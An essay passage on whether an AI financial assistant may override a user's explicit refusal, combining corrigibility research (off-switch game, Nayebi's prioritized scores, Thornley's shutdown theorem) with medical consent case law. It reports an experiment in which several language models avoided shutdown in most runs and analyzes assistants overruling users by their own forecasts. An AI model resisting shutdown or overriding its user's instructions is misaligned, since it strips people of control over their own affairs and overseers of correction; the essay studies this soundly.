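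The off-switch game assumes that a rational human refuses only when U is negative, so it has to count turning down an act with a positive U as an error. If Nadia says clearly that she accepts the forecast and refuses anyway, an assistant that follows this model should conclude that she errs more often than it had estimated. A designer could handle her instruction in three ways.

Someone who wants the final say will reject the assistant's use of its estimate whether the fund is good or bad for her, so her refusal is not evidence about U. The expected value of buying stays at 7 after this refusal, whereas it fell to 3.8 after an ordinary "no". An assistant that treats everything as evidence would therefore give the more fundamental refusal less weight than the ordinary one.

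The assistant could treat Nadia's refusal as a **preference about process**, learning that she cares how decisions about her money are made as well as how they turn out. If it assigns a value of −8 to overruling her, buying the fund is worth 7 − 8 = −1, so it leaves the money in cash. This is a clear improvement. The assistant might also learn that she minds being overruled about transfers but not about which day it pays the gas bill.

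But a good enough forecast can still outweigh that penalty, just as it could outweigh any number of points for her wish. At 99% confidence, buying is worth 9.7 − 8 = 1.7. The assistant also has to estimate the penalty of 8. Benavoli and colleagues note that a system that learns only from someone's rankings can recover the order of their preferences, but not the exact utilities. And if the assistant estimates how much an idealized Nadia would mind, the actual Nadia has lost control again, as she did under CEV.

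A penalty for overruling people can even discourage the assistant from asking them. If the penalty applies only when the assistant goes against an explicit refusal, buying before the customer has said anything is still worth 7, while asking and then obeying is worth 5.7.

The last option is to treat the refusal as a constraint outside the objective. The assistant can go on estimating U, but it may not use the estimate to justify acting against Nadia's word. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) comes closest to formalizing this. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi proves that an AI with a single reward summed over time cannot meet all the standard conditions for corrigibility in every environment of a broad class that includes ways to tamper with the reward.

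Nayebi therefore gives the AI five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward it for waiting for the human's decision, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task well. The task score has fixed limits, and the weights are large enough that no possible task result can make up for a failure to wait, so no forecast can be good enough to override the human. For example, if the task score ranges from −20 to +20, acting can never gain more than 40 over waiting, so a deference score that makes a difference of more than 40 will outweigh it. The actual conditions are stricter, because deference also has to outweigh the three scores ranked between it and the task score.

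In a one-round version of the game, Nayebi proves that such an AI always waits for the human, however badly she judges and whatever either of them knows. It would therefore still defer at the 30% error rate that ended deference in Nadia's case. Nayebi also proves that a deferential AI can leave people worse off on average, and that an AI that ignores their commands can leave them better off. To show that people don't lose on average, Nayebi assumes that they will stop the AI whenever they should expect its act to be worse than shutting down, and that shutting down does no harm on average.

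An assistant that waited for Nadia to approve everything would be tiresome, since she would have to confirm her rent payment every month. She needs a narrower constraint that applies when its prediction conflicts with her instruction.

### Obeying without agreeing

A system can rate an act as best and still not do it, though this may seem odd. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares this to a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when its owner says so. The dog would still rather eat the thing, other things being equal, but it prefers to drop it given the command. In the same way, the assistant can prefer the fund, other things being equal, and prefer cash given Nadia's refusal.

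This also suggests why some results about shutdown look discouraging. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley, which shows that an agent will interfere with its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed. One of the theorem's assumptions is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Nadia is asking for an assistant that breaks this assumption, one that cares whether it got a good result by going against her.

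Other recent work also stops relying on the system's uncertainty about what people want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result requires an AI that already tries to maximize a human's utility, and proposes a way to make an AI with any goal accept changes to that goal. *The Oversight Game* (2025) leaves preferences aside and studies when to use limited human oversight. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the preference learning but has the human send a shutdown command alongside her preferences, roughly as Nadia did with her two instructions.

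These theorems describe idealized agents, and the language models behind today's assistants may not behave like any of them. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models of the time, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown cut this rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply.

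Thorstad's main objection to corrigible designs is that they impose a "safety tax" by making systems perform worse. He thinks the arguments that AI will catastrophically resist shutdown need more support before anyone can say whether the tax is justified. In Nadia's case, the tax is 1.3 per encounter if the assistant's figures are right. But the reason to accept it is that the money is hers, which is true however likely a catastrophe is.

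An assistant that treats Nadia's refusal as a constraint still needs evidence of what she said and what she meant it to cover. Neth distinguishes a noisy line that turns "yes" into "no" from a person who lies or deceives herself about what she wants. If the line is noisy, the assistant should treat what it heard as evidence of what she said and ask her to repeat it. If it heard her correctly and thinks she is deceiving herself, it can tell her so, but the constraint still applies.

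### Who decides what counts as a mistake

Without a constraint, the assistant's decision depends heavily on the 30% error rate. It would have obeyed Nadia if the designer had set the rate at 15%, but overridden her at 20%. She would probably never see the number. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Carey that an AI with wrong initial beliefs about a human's rationality or values can resist correction even inside the framework meant to make it defer.

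It is also unclear how anyone would measure the rate. To count Nadia's mistakes, the assistant needs a standard for what is good for her that doesn't depend on what she says, and the obvious candidate is its own model of her idealized preferences. But if it uses that model, every refusal that contradicts the model counts as a mistake, which raises her estimated error rate and gives her next refusal less weight. The people who disagree with the assistant most often would then have the least influence over it.

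The same issue arises when companies train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask whether developers should correct this feedback for known quirks of human judgement. They ask whether the "true" values behind the quirks are real, whether a correction might discard valuable information, and whether someone could abuse corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. A company could ignore refusals by classifying them as noise, and this could look like a legitimate correction.

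In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) worry more about leaving people's mistakes uncorrected. People generally agree that if they prefer x to y and y to z, they should prefer x to z, but experiments show that they often choose otherwise. Rodemann and colleagues think this is usually an oversight, so an AI that copied these choices would copy the oversight instead of serving people's real interests. They would rather align AI with explicit principles that people accept in advance. One method they recommend infers that someone prefers x to z from the other two answers and never asks about that pair. This guarantees consistency, but asking might have revealed a mistake in one of the earlier answers.

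Rodemann and colleagues support their case by comparing two ways of generating text from an older language model, GPT-2 XL. The first method scored higher on resemblance to human writing, while the second scored higher on a measure based on principles such as coherence and variety. Human judges preferred the second method's text, and 66% of them found it more coherent. This is a fair point against imitating what people do, but it hardly supports overruling what people say, because the researchers relied on people's stated preferences to decide which text was better.

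Their argument is strongest when people break a rule they themselves accept. Even then, the designer doesn't have to make the correction. If Nadia said she preferred cash to bonds, bonds to shares and shares to cash, the assistant could show her the conflict and let her resolve it, as the economists did with the Cornell students. Her refusal to be idealized involves no such conflict, because she can consistently want her savings in cash and want the assistant to go by what she says.

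## Whether a refusal must be informed or reasonable: the law of consent

Courts have dealt with versions of Nadia's problem for decades. In these cases, a patient refuses treatment that almost anyone who understood the facts would accept, and the doctors want to know whether they must obey. English and Canadian judges ask whether the patient was able to decide and really did decide, but not whether she decided well. They can therefore call some refusals invalid without working out what would have been best for the patient. Nadia's assistant had no such method when it estimated how often she is wrong.

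### Reasons that are bad or missing

In July 1992, a young woman known as Miss T was in an English hospital with pneumonia. She was 34 weeks pregnant and had just been in a road accident. Her mother was a fervent Jehovah's Witness. The faith forbids blood transfusions, but Miss T had never joined it. After some time alone with her mother, she unexpectedly told a nurse that she didn't want a transfusion. That night she went into labour and, after more time alone with her mother, repeated her refusal.

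Miss T asked whether the hospital could use something else, such as a sugar solution. A doctor said it could, though other fluids carried oxygen less well. The doctor also said that transfusions were not often necessary after a caesarean. She signed a refusal form that nobody had explained to her. The baby was stillborn, and Miss T was soon sedated and on a ventilator. Her consultant would have given her blood at once if she hadn't refused it.

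In *Re T* (1992), the Court of Appeal judges agreed that a hospital could give a woman blood despite her refusal. But Lord Donaldson began by saying that an adult with capacity may refuse treatment for reasons that are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent", even if she may die as a result.

Miss T's refusal failed on other grounds, none of which depended on whether accepting blood was the wiser choice. The trial judge found that she was able to decide, but that her refusal didn't cover an emergency in which she might die without blood. The staff had led her to think that such an emergency was unlikely and that blood substitutes would be enough. Lord Donaldson thought there was also ample evidence that pain, drugs and illness had left her unable to make a binding decision, and that her mother's influence would have undermined it anyway.

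He also considered what doctors should do when a patient has refused treatment, lost consciousness and become much more ill. He said they may ask whether she meant her refusal to cover the new situation, but they must not conclude that she would have changed her mind, because that would deny her right to decide. This comes close to rejecting outright the view that a refusal counts only if an idealized version of the person would repeat it.

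It can be hard to tell the two questions apart. The trial judge relied partly on evidence from Miss T's father, who had no doubt that she would take blood rather than die. Officially, his evidence helped show what her refusal had meant, but it was also a prediction of what she would say now. An assistant could misuse the same method by reading Nadia's refusal more and more narrowly, until it covered only the cases where the assistant already agreed with her. To avoid this, the assistant would have to go by what she had in mind when she refused. Nadia plainly had the index fund in mind, since the assistant had just suggested it.

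Lord Donaldson also rejected the idea that a refusal must be informed to be valid. The patient only has to know in broad terms what the treatment is and what it does. A doctor who fails to explain the risks may be negligent, but the refusal is still valid. If he misinforms her, the refusal may be invalid. By this standard, Nadia knows enough about cash and index funds without a month of study. Her refusal would be more doubtful if she had refused because of the false story about the assistant's commission. But since she is awake, the assistant can tell her the truth and ask again.

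However, the law does not treat accepting and refusing treatment alike. Lord Donaldson said that doctors should resolve real doubts about a refusal in favour of preserving life, and that a more serious decision requires greater capacity. Both rules make it harder to refuse a life-saving transfusion than to refuse something with lower stakes, such as an index fund.

### Panic and the test of capacity

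The Court of Appeal's *Re MB* (1997) concerned a woman of about 23 who wanted a caesarean but was terrified of needles. Her baby was coming feet first, and the doctors put the risk to it at 50%. She signed consent forms, then refused the injection. She agreed to anaesthesia by mask, changed her mind, and agreed again. That evening she climbed onto the operating table, saw the mask and pushed it away. A judge authorized treatment within the hour, and the court dismissed her appeal at about one in the morning. After hearing the result, she signed another form and cooperated fully, and a healthy boy was born.

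The psychiatrist had no doubt that the patient understood why she needed a caesarean and consented to it. But he said that when she panicked, "her fear dominated all", and she couldn't hold anything else in mind long enough to make a choice. The judges concluded that she temporarily lacked capacity to decide about the needle, even though she had made a good decision about the surgery.

The judges asked whether her fear had stopped her from weighing the information, not whether she identified with the fear or how deep it went. If she had been equally frightened but still able to weigh the risks, her refusal would have stood. The decision may resemble Enoch's verdict that a fear of needles protects a refusal less than a religious conviction does, but it rests on a different test.

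The judges said that when a pregnant woman has capacity, doctors may try to persuade her, but if they fail, they can do nothing more, even if her child will die. The judges noted that women in earlier cases were often pleased with the outcome of treatment they had refused, but said this was not strictly relevant. A year later, the Court of Appeal held in *MS, R (on the application of) v Collins and Another* (1998) that a forced caesarean had infringed a woman's autonomy, and that her right was not weakened just because her choice might seem "morally repugnant".

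Doctors and judges can still let their opinion of a choice affect how they judge the person's capacity. *Re MB* allows this to a degree, because irrationality may be evidence of incapacity, though it isn't incapacity itself. The judgment describes an earlier case in which a woman in labour said she would rather die than have another caesarean. The obstetrician thought she was fully competent. The judge, who had very little time, decided that someone who seemed to accept her own death couldn't be weighing things properly. The Court of Appeal doubted that he had enough evidence to disagree with the obstetrician. If a shocking refusal were enough to prove incapacity, the right to refuse would cover only choices that others found acceptable.

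Some early tests of capacity made that mistake. *Capacity, Informed Consent, and Third-Party Decision-Making* (Appel, 2024) describes a 1977 survey by Loren Roth, Alan Meisel and Charles Lidz, who found five standards in use. One required only that the patient express a choice. The others required a "reasonable" outcome, "rational" reasons, the ability to understand the risks and benefits, or actual understanding of them. The outcome and reasons standards would let a doctor reject a refusal because it was a bad decision.

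The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, avoids those two standards. Everyone must presume that a person has capacity until someone shows otherwise, and must take practicable steps to help the person decide before concluding that they can't. Under the Act, an unwise decision is not enough to show incapacity. A person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes them unable to do at least one of the following:

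- understand the information relevant to the decision
- retain it for long enough to decide
- use or weigh it
- communicate the decision

The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way. Hospitals read *Re MB* together with the Act. University Hospital Southampton's *Needle phobia*, for example, explains that panic and irrationality may be symptoms of incapacity but don't amount to it by themselves.

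Nadia would pass this test easily. She doesn't know much about the history of share prices, but neither do most people, and such ignorance is not an impairment of the mind. The assistant's prediction that she would choose differently after a month of study isn't evidence of incapacity either, because most people would make at least some of their decisions differently after a month of study.

### The card in Mrs. Malette's purse

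In June 1979, Georgette Malette arrived unconscious at a hospital in northern Ontario after a car crash that killed her husband. A nurse found a card in her purse. Mrs. Malette had signed it, but it was undated and unwitnessed. On it she identified herself as a Jehovah's Witness, refused blood "under any circumstances", and said she fully realized what this implied. Dr. David Shulman read the card, decided that she needed blood to survive, and gave it to her himself. When her daughter arrived and told him to stop, he refused.

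Mrs. Malette recovered and sued. The trial judge found that Dr. Shulman had treated her competently and might well have saved her life, but ordered him to pay $20,000 for battery, the legal wrong of touching someone without permission. The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the award in *Malette v. Shulman* (1990).

Dr. Shulman had wondered whether Mrs. Malette still held the same beliefs, whether her family had pressed her to sign, whether she had known the risks, and whether she would have changed her mind if he could have advised her. An assistant could ask the same questions about Nadia. The court accepted that real evidence against the card's validity would have entitled Dr. Shulman to treat Mrs. Malette as in any other emergency. But he had only questions that a doctor could ask about anybody's card.

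His lawyer also argued that a refusal had to be informed, and that an unconscious patient couldn't give an informed one. The court left the general point open but held that the lack of medical advice couldn't cancel instructions she had written for a situation where advice would be impossible. It helped that she had refused a single procedure that most people understand, since a card refusing "anything unnatural" would have been much harder to apply.

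The Ontario court also explained that doctors may treat an unconscious stranger in an emergency without permission because the law assumes that she, as a reasonable person, would want help. Some judges call this implied consent. This court preferred to say that necessity gives the doctor a privilege to act, but the assumption is the same. When the doctor knows that she has refused the treatment, he can no longer make that assumption. He doesn't have to weigh her refusal against his prediction of what she would want, because the prediction matters only when he doesn't know her wishes.

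In *Re T*, Lord Donaldson discussed a doctor who learns that an unconscious patient is a Jehovah's Witness but has no evidence that the patient ever refused blood. The doctor should avoid or postpone a transfusion for as long as possible, but isn't bound by the patient's likely wishes. The same would apply if a relative told the doctor what the patient would have chosen.

American law goes further and allows researchers to enrol unconscious people in trials of emergency treatments without their consent. A 1996 Food and Drug Administration rule, 21 CFR 50.24, sets strict conditions. The patients must be in a life-threatening situation for which existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, the trial must offer them some prospect of direct benefit, and it must be impracticable to run the trial with consent. Researchers have to consult the communities involved and publicize the trial before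 it starts. If they can't reach a patient's legal representative in time, they must try to give a family member the chance to object.

The rule doesn't require researchers to offer an opt-out bracelet, but some trials have done so. In the 2000s, people who didn't want to join an American trial of PolyHeme, a blood substitute, could wear one to tell the ambulance crew. This respects the same principle as Mrs. Malette's card, but the person refusing has to hear about the trial, send for the bracelet and wear it every day in case they are in an accident. If few people wear one, that may be because few object or because few have heard of the trial. A company that hid its opt-out from idealization would have the same difficulty interpreting a low number of refusals.

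### Where the law does imagine a better-informed patient

Courts sometimes ask what a patient would have decided with more information, usually when an injured patient sues a doctor for not mentioning a risk. In the American case *Canterbury v Spence* (1972), a surgeon operated on the back of a 19-year-old without telling him that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. The surgeon told the young man's mother that the operation was no more serious than any other. Soon after the operation, the patient fell in hospital and developed paralysis.

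The judges used an imaginary patient to decide what doctors must disclose and whether the surgeon's silence had caused the injury. Doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider significant. The surgeon's silence did not cause the injury if the patient would have had the operation even after being told of the risk.

The judges didn't want to rely on the patient's own answer to this second question, because a man who has been paralysed will naturally say he would have refused. They asked instead what a prudent person in his position would have decided. This protects surgeons from claims made in hindsight, but it could be unfair to an unusual patient who really would have refused an operation that most people accept.

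The judges had to imagine a decision only because the surgeon had prevented an informed one. They said that a patient who heard about the risks and chose before the operation "did exactly what he wanted to do". Nadia chose after hearing the assistant's prediction, so nobody has to reconstruct her decision.

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court paid more attention to the actual patient. Mrs. Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her about this risk, although she had said she was worried about the delivery. This happened, and her son was gravely injured. The court held that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to find it significant, or if they should know that this particular patient would.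 On causation, the judges asked what Mrs. Montgomery herself would have done if warned, and concluded that she would probably have chosen a caesarean.

Their best evidence came from the obstetrician, who had testified that diabetic women who knew about the risk would ask for caesareans. She thought caesareans were not in their interests, so her policy was not to tell them. She had correctly predicted what her patients would prefer if they were informed, and she withheld the information to stop them from forming that preference. The judges accepted that doctors may withhold information in rare cases where it would seriously harm a patient's health, but not to prevent a choice they think is unwise. Doctors should explain which option they prefer and why. An assistant that hid an index fund's fees because it expected them to put Nadia off would repeat the obstetrician's mistake.

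An adviser may also have to explain the risks of saying no. Rena Truman died of cervical cancer at 30. Her doctor testified that he had often told her to have a smear test, and that she had declined because of the cost or because she "just didn't feel like it". But he had never specifically explained that cervical cancer could kill her if it wasn't found early. In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), the Supreme Court of California held by four to three that the jury should have considered whether he had a duty to tell her.

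The doctor argued that patients who reject advice should themselves ask about the consequences of refusing. The majority replied that people who refuse treatment know no more about medicine than people who accept it. But because the decision was Mrs. Truman's, the majority rejected the claim that he should have done the test despite her refusal. Lawyers call this doctrine informed refusal. It requires the adviser to explain the consequences of refusing, but it does not make a patient's ignorance a reason to override her. It therefore conflicts less than it seems to with Lord Donaldson's rejection of a concept with the same name.

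To win damages, Mrs. Truman's children would have to show that a prudent person would have taken the test and that their mother would have taken it too. If she would still have refused after a full explanation, even unreasonably, they would lose.

| Case | Whose decision the judges imagine | What the answer settles |
|---|---|---|
| *Canterbury v Spence* | A prudent person in the patient's position | Whether the doctor's silence caused the injury |
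| *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* | The patient herself | Whether the doctor's silence caused the injury |
| *Truman v. Thomas* | Both a prudent person and the patient | Whether the doctor's silence caused the death |
| *Malette v. Shulman* | A reasonable person in an emergency | Whether a doctor may treat someone who can't answer and has left no refusal |

None of these imaginary patients can overrule a real one who has refused.

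The dissenting judges in *Truman* worried that doctors would spend most of their day explaining tests to healthy people. An AI assistant can explain things quickly, but its users still have limited time to read. In *Montgomery*, the judges said that doctors don't meet their duty by "bombarding" patients with technical information or routinely demanding a signature. Similarly, a company wouldn't have informed Nadia of the case for index funds by putting it on page 40 of its terms of service.

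The law also lets adults decline information, even when they are consenting to something dangerous. The *Montgomery* judges compared a patient who doesn't want to discuss the risks of treatment to someone who ignores the leaflet in a box of medicine. The doctor doesn't have to make her listen, and she can still agree to the treatment. It would be strange if Nadia could decline information before surgery but had to finish a course on investing before she could keep her savings in cash.

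### Capable patients who make grave mistakes

The philosopher Jennifer Hawkins argues that the usual tests of capacity miss some people who need protection. *The True Self and Decision-Making Capacity* (Toomey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) describes one of her examples, a patient with anorexia who refuses to eat although he has a good chance of recovering and living many years he would value. Another is a patient in temporary grief who declines life-sustaining treatment. Both can understand and reason well enough to pass these tests. Hawkins would let doctors overrule such patients if there is good evidence that they are making a serious mistake about their own good, and if they are known to have a condition that makes such mistakes more likely.

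This proposal is appealing because it is hard to be satisfied with a rule that lets someone die of a grief that would probably have eased in a few months. But it wouldn't cover Nadia, who has no such condition. Her assistant couldn't cite biases that nearly everyone has, because these don't make her more likely than other people to go wrong. The proposal better fits a widower who, a week after the funeral, tells his assistant to give away all his savings and never question him about it.

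In *Autonomy*, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) distinguish autonomy as part of a good life from autonomy as a basis for rights, and quote the philosopher Joel Feinberg's claim that self-rule requires "a right to err". On their view, everyone above the threshold of competence has this right equally. This suggests a reply to Hawkins, whose rule could deny a patient with a diagnosis the right to make the same terrible choice that a stubborn patient is allowed to make.

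DeGrazia and Millum don't treat rights as absolute, and they think a person acts autonomously only if he could have decided in light of his own values. That condition suggests a way to handle some of Hawkins's cases without judging the outcome. If anorexia has taken over a patient's thinking as panic took over Miss MB's, he can't weigh the decision and lacks capacity to make it. Otherwise, his diagnosis alone is a weak reason to overrule him.

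This doesn't solve every case, because grief can change what someone cares about while leaving them able to weigh things. For the widower, delaying the transfers for a few weeks and asking again is probably enough. Someone refusing food may not have a few weeks, and in that case Hawkins's argument is much harder to answer.

Toomey and colleagues interpret Hawkins as protecting the patient's "true self", and their surveys suggest that many people think this way. They asked Americans about a character with substantial cognitive decline who wanted, or didn't want, a medical treatment. Most participants would have followed the character's wishes, because they thought the character was still their true self. So they seem to have cared less about cognitive ability than Hawkins or the courts do. But other people would have to decide which self is the true one, which Berlin warned against.

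A good outcome doesn't settle whether it was right to overrule someone, either. In another commentary on Hawkins, Emily Largent recalls Dax Cowart, who was burned over 65% of his body in an explosion in 1973. A psychiatrist found that he had capacity, but his doctors treated him for months against his will. He lost his sight and parts of his fingers. He later attempted suicide, but he also became a lawyer and married. For the rest of his life, he argued that the doctors should have let him refuse.

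### Whether ignorance reduces autonomy

Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, argues that ignorance can undermine a person's consent but not her autonomy, meaning her direction of her own decisions. He rejects a common justification for informed consent, which is that people who act on ignorance or false beliefs are less autonomous. If that justification were right, an assistant could argue that Nadia's refusal deserves less respect because she hasn't done the month of study.

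He discusses an example from Tom Dougherty in which Candace asks Courtney to store some antique skis. The skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney refuses to store the property of dictators. In one version, Candace knows this and hides the skis' history. In the other, neither woman knows the history. Courtney's state of mind is the same in both, so if deception makes her less autonomous in the first version, it seems ignorance must too in the second.

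Taylor's account of deception suggests an answer. Candace takes control of Courtney's decision if she hides the truth, but if neither of them knows it, Courtney still directs herself, though she acts on a false belief. She may still not have validly consented to storing Stalin's skis. This is why Taylor thinks doctors should inform patients for the sake of consent rather than autonomy.

If he is right, refusing should require less information than agreeing. Someone who lets an assistant override her needs to know what she is permitting, because ignorance could invalidate her permission. Nadia gives no permission when she refuses, so a company has much less reason to test the understanding of people who turn idealization down than of people who accept it.

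Taylor quotes the best case for the other side, which comes from the philosopher Sarah Buss. Buss argues that if someone does a thing only because she falsely believes it will help her avoid something else, there is an obvious sense in which she hasn't authorized what she is doing. Suppose Nadia has never heard of inflation and keeps her savings in cash so that they won't lose value. She would be causing the loss she wanted to avoid. Taylor can agree that this is a strong reason to tell her about inflation, but it is not a reason to move her money if she still wants cash after hearing about it.

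### Where an assistant differs from a doctor

The medical cases are mostly about unwanted contact with someone's body, which the law protects more strictly than almost anything else. Moving Nadia's savings would not be battery. The rules about her money come largely from contracts and the duties of agents, and a company can write some of those rules itself. DeGrazia and Millum point out that what it takes to outweigh a right depends partly on the importance of the interest it protects, so a refusal about savings may be easier to outweigh than a refusal of surgery. But there is also far less reason to override Nadia's refusal. It could cost her some investment returns, while judges have upheld refusals that could kill the patient.

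A doctor who accepts a refusal can usually leave the patient's body alone, and Nadia's assistant can likewise leave the cash where it is. But other systems can't respond to a refusal by doing nothing. If someone tells a news app not to guess what they would want to read on reflection, the app still has to put the stories in some order.

Judges also tend to consider one decision at a time. Miss MB had capacity to decide about a caesarean but not about a needle, and Mrs. Malette's card covered one well-known procedure. Nadia's instruction to go by what she says now could apply to thousands of choices over many years, including some that neither she nor the company has thought of. The question in Miss T's case, whether a refusal covers a new situation, would come up all the time, though Nadia is usually awake and could answer it herself.

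The greatest practical difference between a doctor and an AI assistant may be that other people can check what a doctor does. When Miss MB's doctors doubted her capacity, a psychiatrist examined her, a barrister spoke for her, and judges sat past midnight to hear the case. In Miss T's case, a doctor said by telephone that she had not been fully rational when she refused. He changed his evidence completely at the full hearing, and the trial judge changed his finding about her capacity. An assistant that wrongly decided Nadia was too confused to refuse could act on that mistake in a second, and repeat it with a million other customers, before anyone questioned it. It could also keep trying to persuade her for much longer than a doctor would, sending a message every hour. English law permits strong persuasion as long as it doesn't overbear the patient's will, but the judges had persuasion by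 relatives and doctors in mind, not by software.

A more accurate assistant would reduce some of these dangers, and Yudkowsky's reasons for deferring to Fred would then be much weaker. Mrs. Malette's case gives less support to the idea that accuracy weakens the reasons to defer. Dr. Shulman had to pay her because she had refused, even though nobody showed that he was careless or wrong about the medicine and he may well have saved her life.

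## Whether a refusal outlasts the capacity to repeat it: advance directives

So far, Nadia has been able to repeat her refusal whenever the assistant raised the subject. Suppose that thirty years later she has dementia and can no longer follow a conversation about money. The assistant still manages her savings and has on file her old instruction to go by what she says, not by what she would say after study. When it asks whether it should now decide for her, she smiles and says yes, as she does to most questions.

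Doctors and judges face this problem when a patient has left an advance directive, instructions for a time when the patient can't decide. Wrigley, in *Consent for others*, describes the usual justification as an extension of ordinary autonomy, in which people's right to decide what happens to them today also covers what happens to them later. But the later patient may in some sense be a different person, and may disagree with the instructions.

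### When the law starts to imagine

American courts broadly apply three standards in order. If the patient left a valid directive that covers the treatment, doctors follow it. If not, somebody makes a substituted judgment, deciding as the patient would have decided. If nobody knows enough about the patient to do that, the decision is based on the patient's best interests. English law has no separate substituted judgment step. Where there is no binding refusal, the patient's past wishes count towards a decision about best interests, and Ruck Keene notes in *Advance Decisions* (2026) that written wishes carry additional weight.

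Both systems use predictions only when the patient's own instructions don't cover the decision. Those predictions can then be very ambitious, as in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977).

Joseph Saikewicz was 67 and had lived in state institutions since 1923. He had a profound intellectual disability, could not speak, and had acute leukemia. Chemotherapy offered a 30–40% chance of remission, probably lasting two to thirteen months, and would make him very ill at first. Without it, he would probably die within weeks or months, with little pain. Most people in this situation choose treatment. A probate judge ordered that he not receive chemotherapy, and he died that September.

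The higher court agreed. It held that the right decision was the one Saikewicz would make if he were competent, but "taking into account the present and future incompetency of the individual". The imagined, competent Saikewicz therefore understands leukemia and remission, and knows that the real Saikewicz never will. He knows that strangers may hold the real Saikewicz down for hours to give him painful drugs, and that nobody will be able to explain why to him.

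This is why the judges gave little weight to the choices of most patients, who know what the pain is for. The judges said a fair comparison would be how many people would accept chemotherapy if they knew only that something unfamiliar would hurt them in a strange place, for benefits they couldn't comprehend.

The Massachusetts test idealizes more openly than any other legal test in this area. It imagines Saikewicz able to have an opinion on the question, whereas CEV gives more knowledge to people who already have opinions. He had never made a comparable decision, so nobody could check the result against one. The judges said they were looking for his own "wants and needs", but admitted that they had to rely more than usual on objective criteria. It is hard to see what the imaginary patient's agreement added to the probate judge's list of burdens and benefits. The exercise did at least make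 the court consider how treatment would feel to this man and not to an average patient, and it overruled no decision of his, because he had never been able to make one.

Substituted judgment began in decisions about money. In 1816, an English court used it for a man who had lost capacity, allowing a gift from his estate to someone he had no duty to support. The court tried to act on the motives that would have moved him. An AI assistant that manages money for someone with dementia would do something similar.

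### How much evidence of a wish is enough

New Jersey's Supreme Court was more sceptical in *Matter of Conroy* (1985). It said that without adequate proof of what a patient wanted, it is "naive to pretend" that anyone is exercising the patient's right to self-determination. Its ruling covered nursing-home residents like Claire Conroy, who had once been competent and were still conscious, but had severe, permanent impairments and about a year or less to live. The court allowed doctors to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment from these patients if any of three tests was met.

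| Test | What the patient wanted | What life with treatment is like |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Clear proof that this patient would have refused | No need to show that suffering outweighs enjoyment |
| Limited-objective | Some trustworthy evidence that the patient would have refused | Unavoidable pain markedly outweighs any enjoyment |
| Pure-objective | No evidence needed | Pain markedly outweighs enjoyment and is so severe that treatment would be inhumane |

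The less anyone knows about the patient's wishes, the worse the suffering has to be to justify stopping treatment. But if the patient had earlier asked to be kept alive in spite of any pain, that instruction overrides the best-interests argument for stopping, even when extreme pain makes that argument strongest.

The judges also said that an offhand remark by a healthy young person isn't clear proof of what they would want twenty years later, but a considered position that someone held for years, wrote down or acted on may well be. An assistant can likewise distinguish Tom's annoyance in the rain from Miriam's religious conviction by looking at how often, how carefully and how recently each of them refused, without building a theory of their deepest desires.

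Five years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990) showed how much depends on the standard of proof. Nancy Cruzan had been in a persistent vegetative state since a car crash in 1983. At 25, she had told a housemate in a fairly serious conversation that she wouldn't want to go on living unless she could live "at least halfway normally". Her parents asked the hospital to stop feeding her through a tube. Missouri's highest court refused to allow this because the conversation wasn't clear and convincing evidence of her wishes, and the Supreme Court held that the Constitution allows a state to require that standard.

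The justices reasoned mainly that wrongly continuing treatment is easier to correct than wrongly stopping it. Someone may discover better evidence or a new therapy while the patient is alive, but a patient whose treatment is wrongly stopped dies. A state may therefore place the risk of error on the people who want to stop treatment. The justices accepted that this might have frustrated what Cruzan wanted, and they held that Missouri didn't have to let her parents decide for her.

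For Nadia, the same reasoning gives different answers depending on how much harm a mistake would do. If the assistant wrongly keeps to her old refusal, she may lose some returns. If it wrongly treats the refusal as lapsed, it could rearrange her finances for years without her being able to notice or object. That favours keeping the refusal. But if keeping to it meant that nobody paid her care home, the mistake would soon be serious, and the assistant should need much less evidence before calling in a person.

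### How an English refusal lapses

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an adult with capacity can refuse a specified treatment in advance. If the refusal is valid and applicable, it has the same effect as one the patient makes, with capacity, when doctors want to act. Most refusals can be spoken. To refuse life-sustaining treatment, the patient must put the refusal in writing, state that it applies even if life is at risk, and sign it or acknowledge the signature before a witness, who also signs. Ruck Keene describes a hospital trust that paid £45,000 to the family of Brenda Grant, whom doctors had fed artificially for 22 months against her written decision.

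A refusal stops being valid if the patient withdraws it while they have capacity, later gives someone else a power of attorney over the same decision, or does anything else "clearly inconsistent" with the refusal remaining their fixed decision. Even a valid refusal doesn't apply if the patient has capacity when the question arises, if the treatment or circumstances differ from those specified, or if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances exist which the patient didn't foresee and which would have affected the decision.

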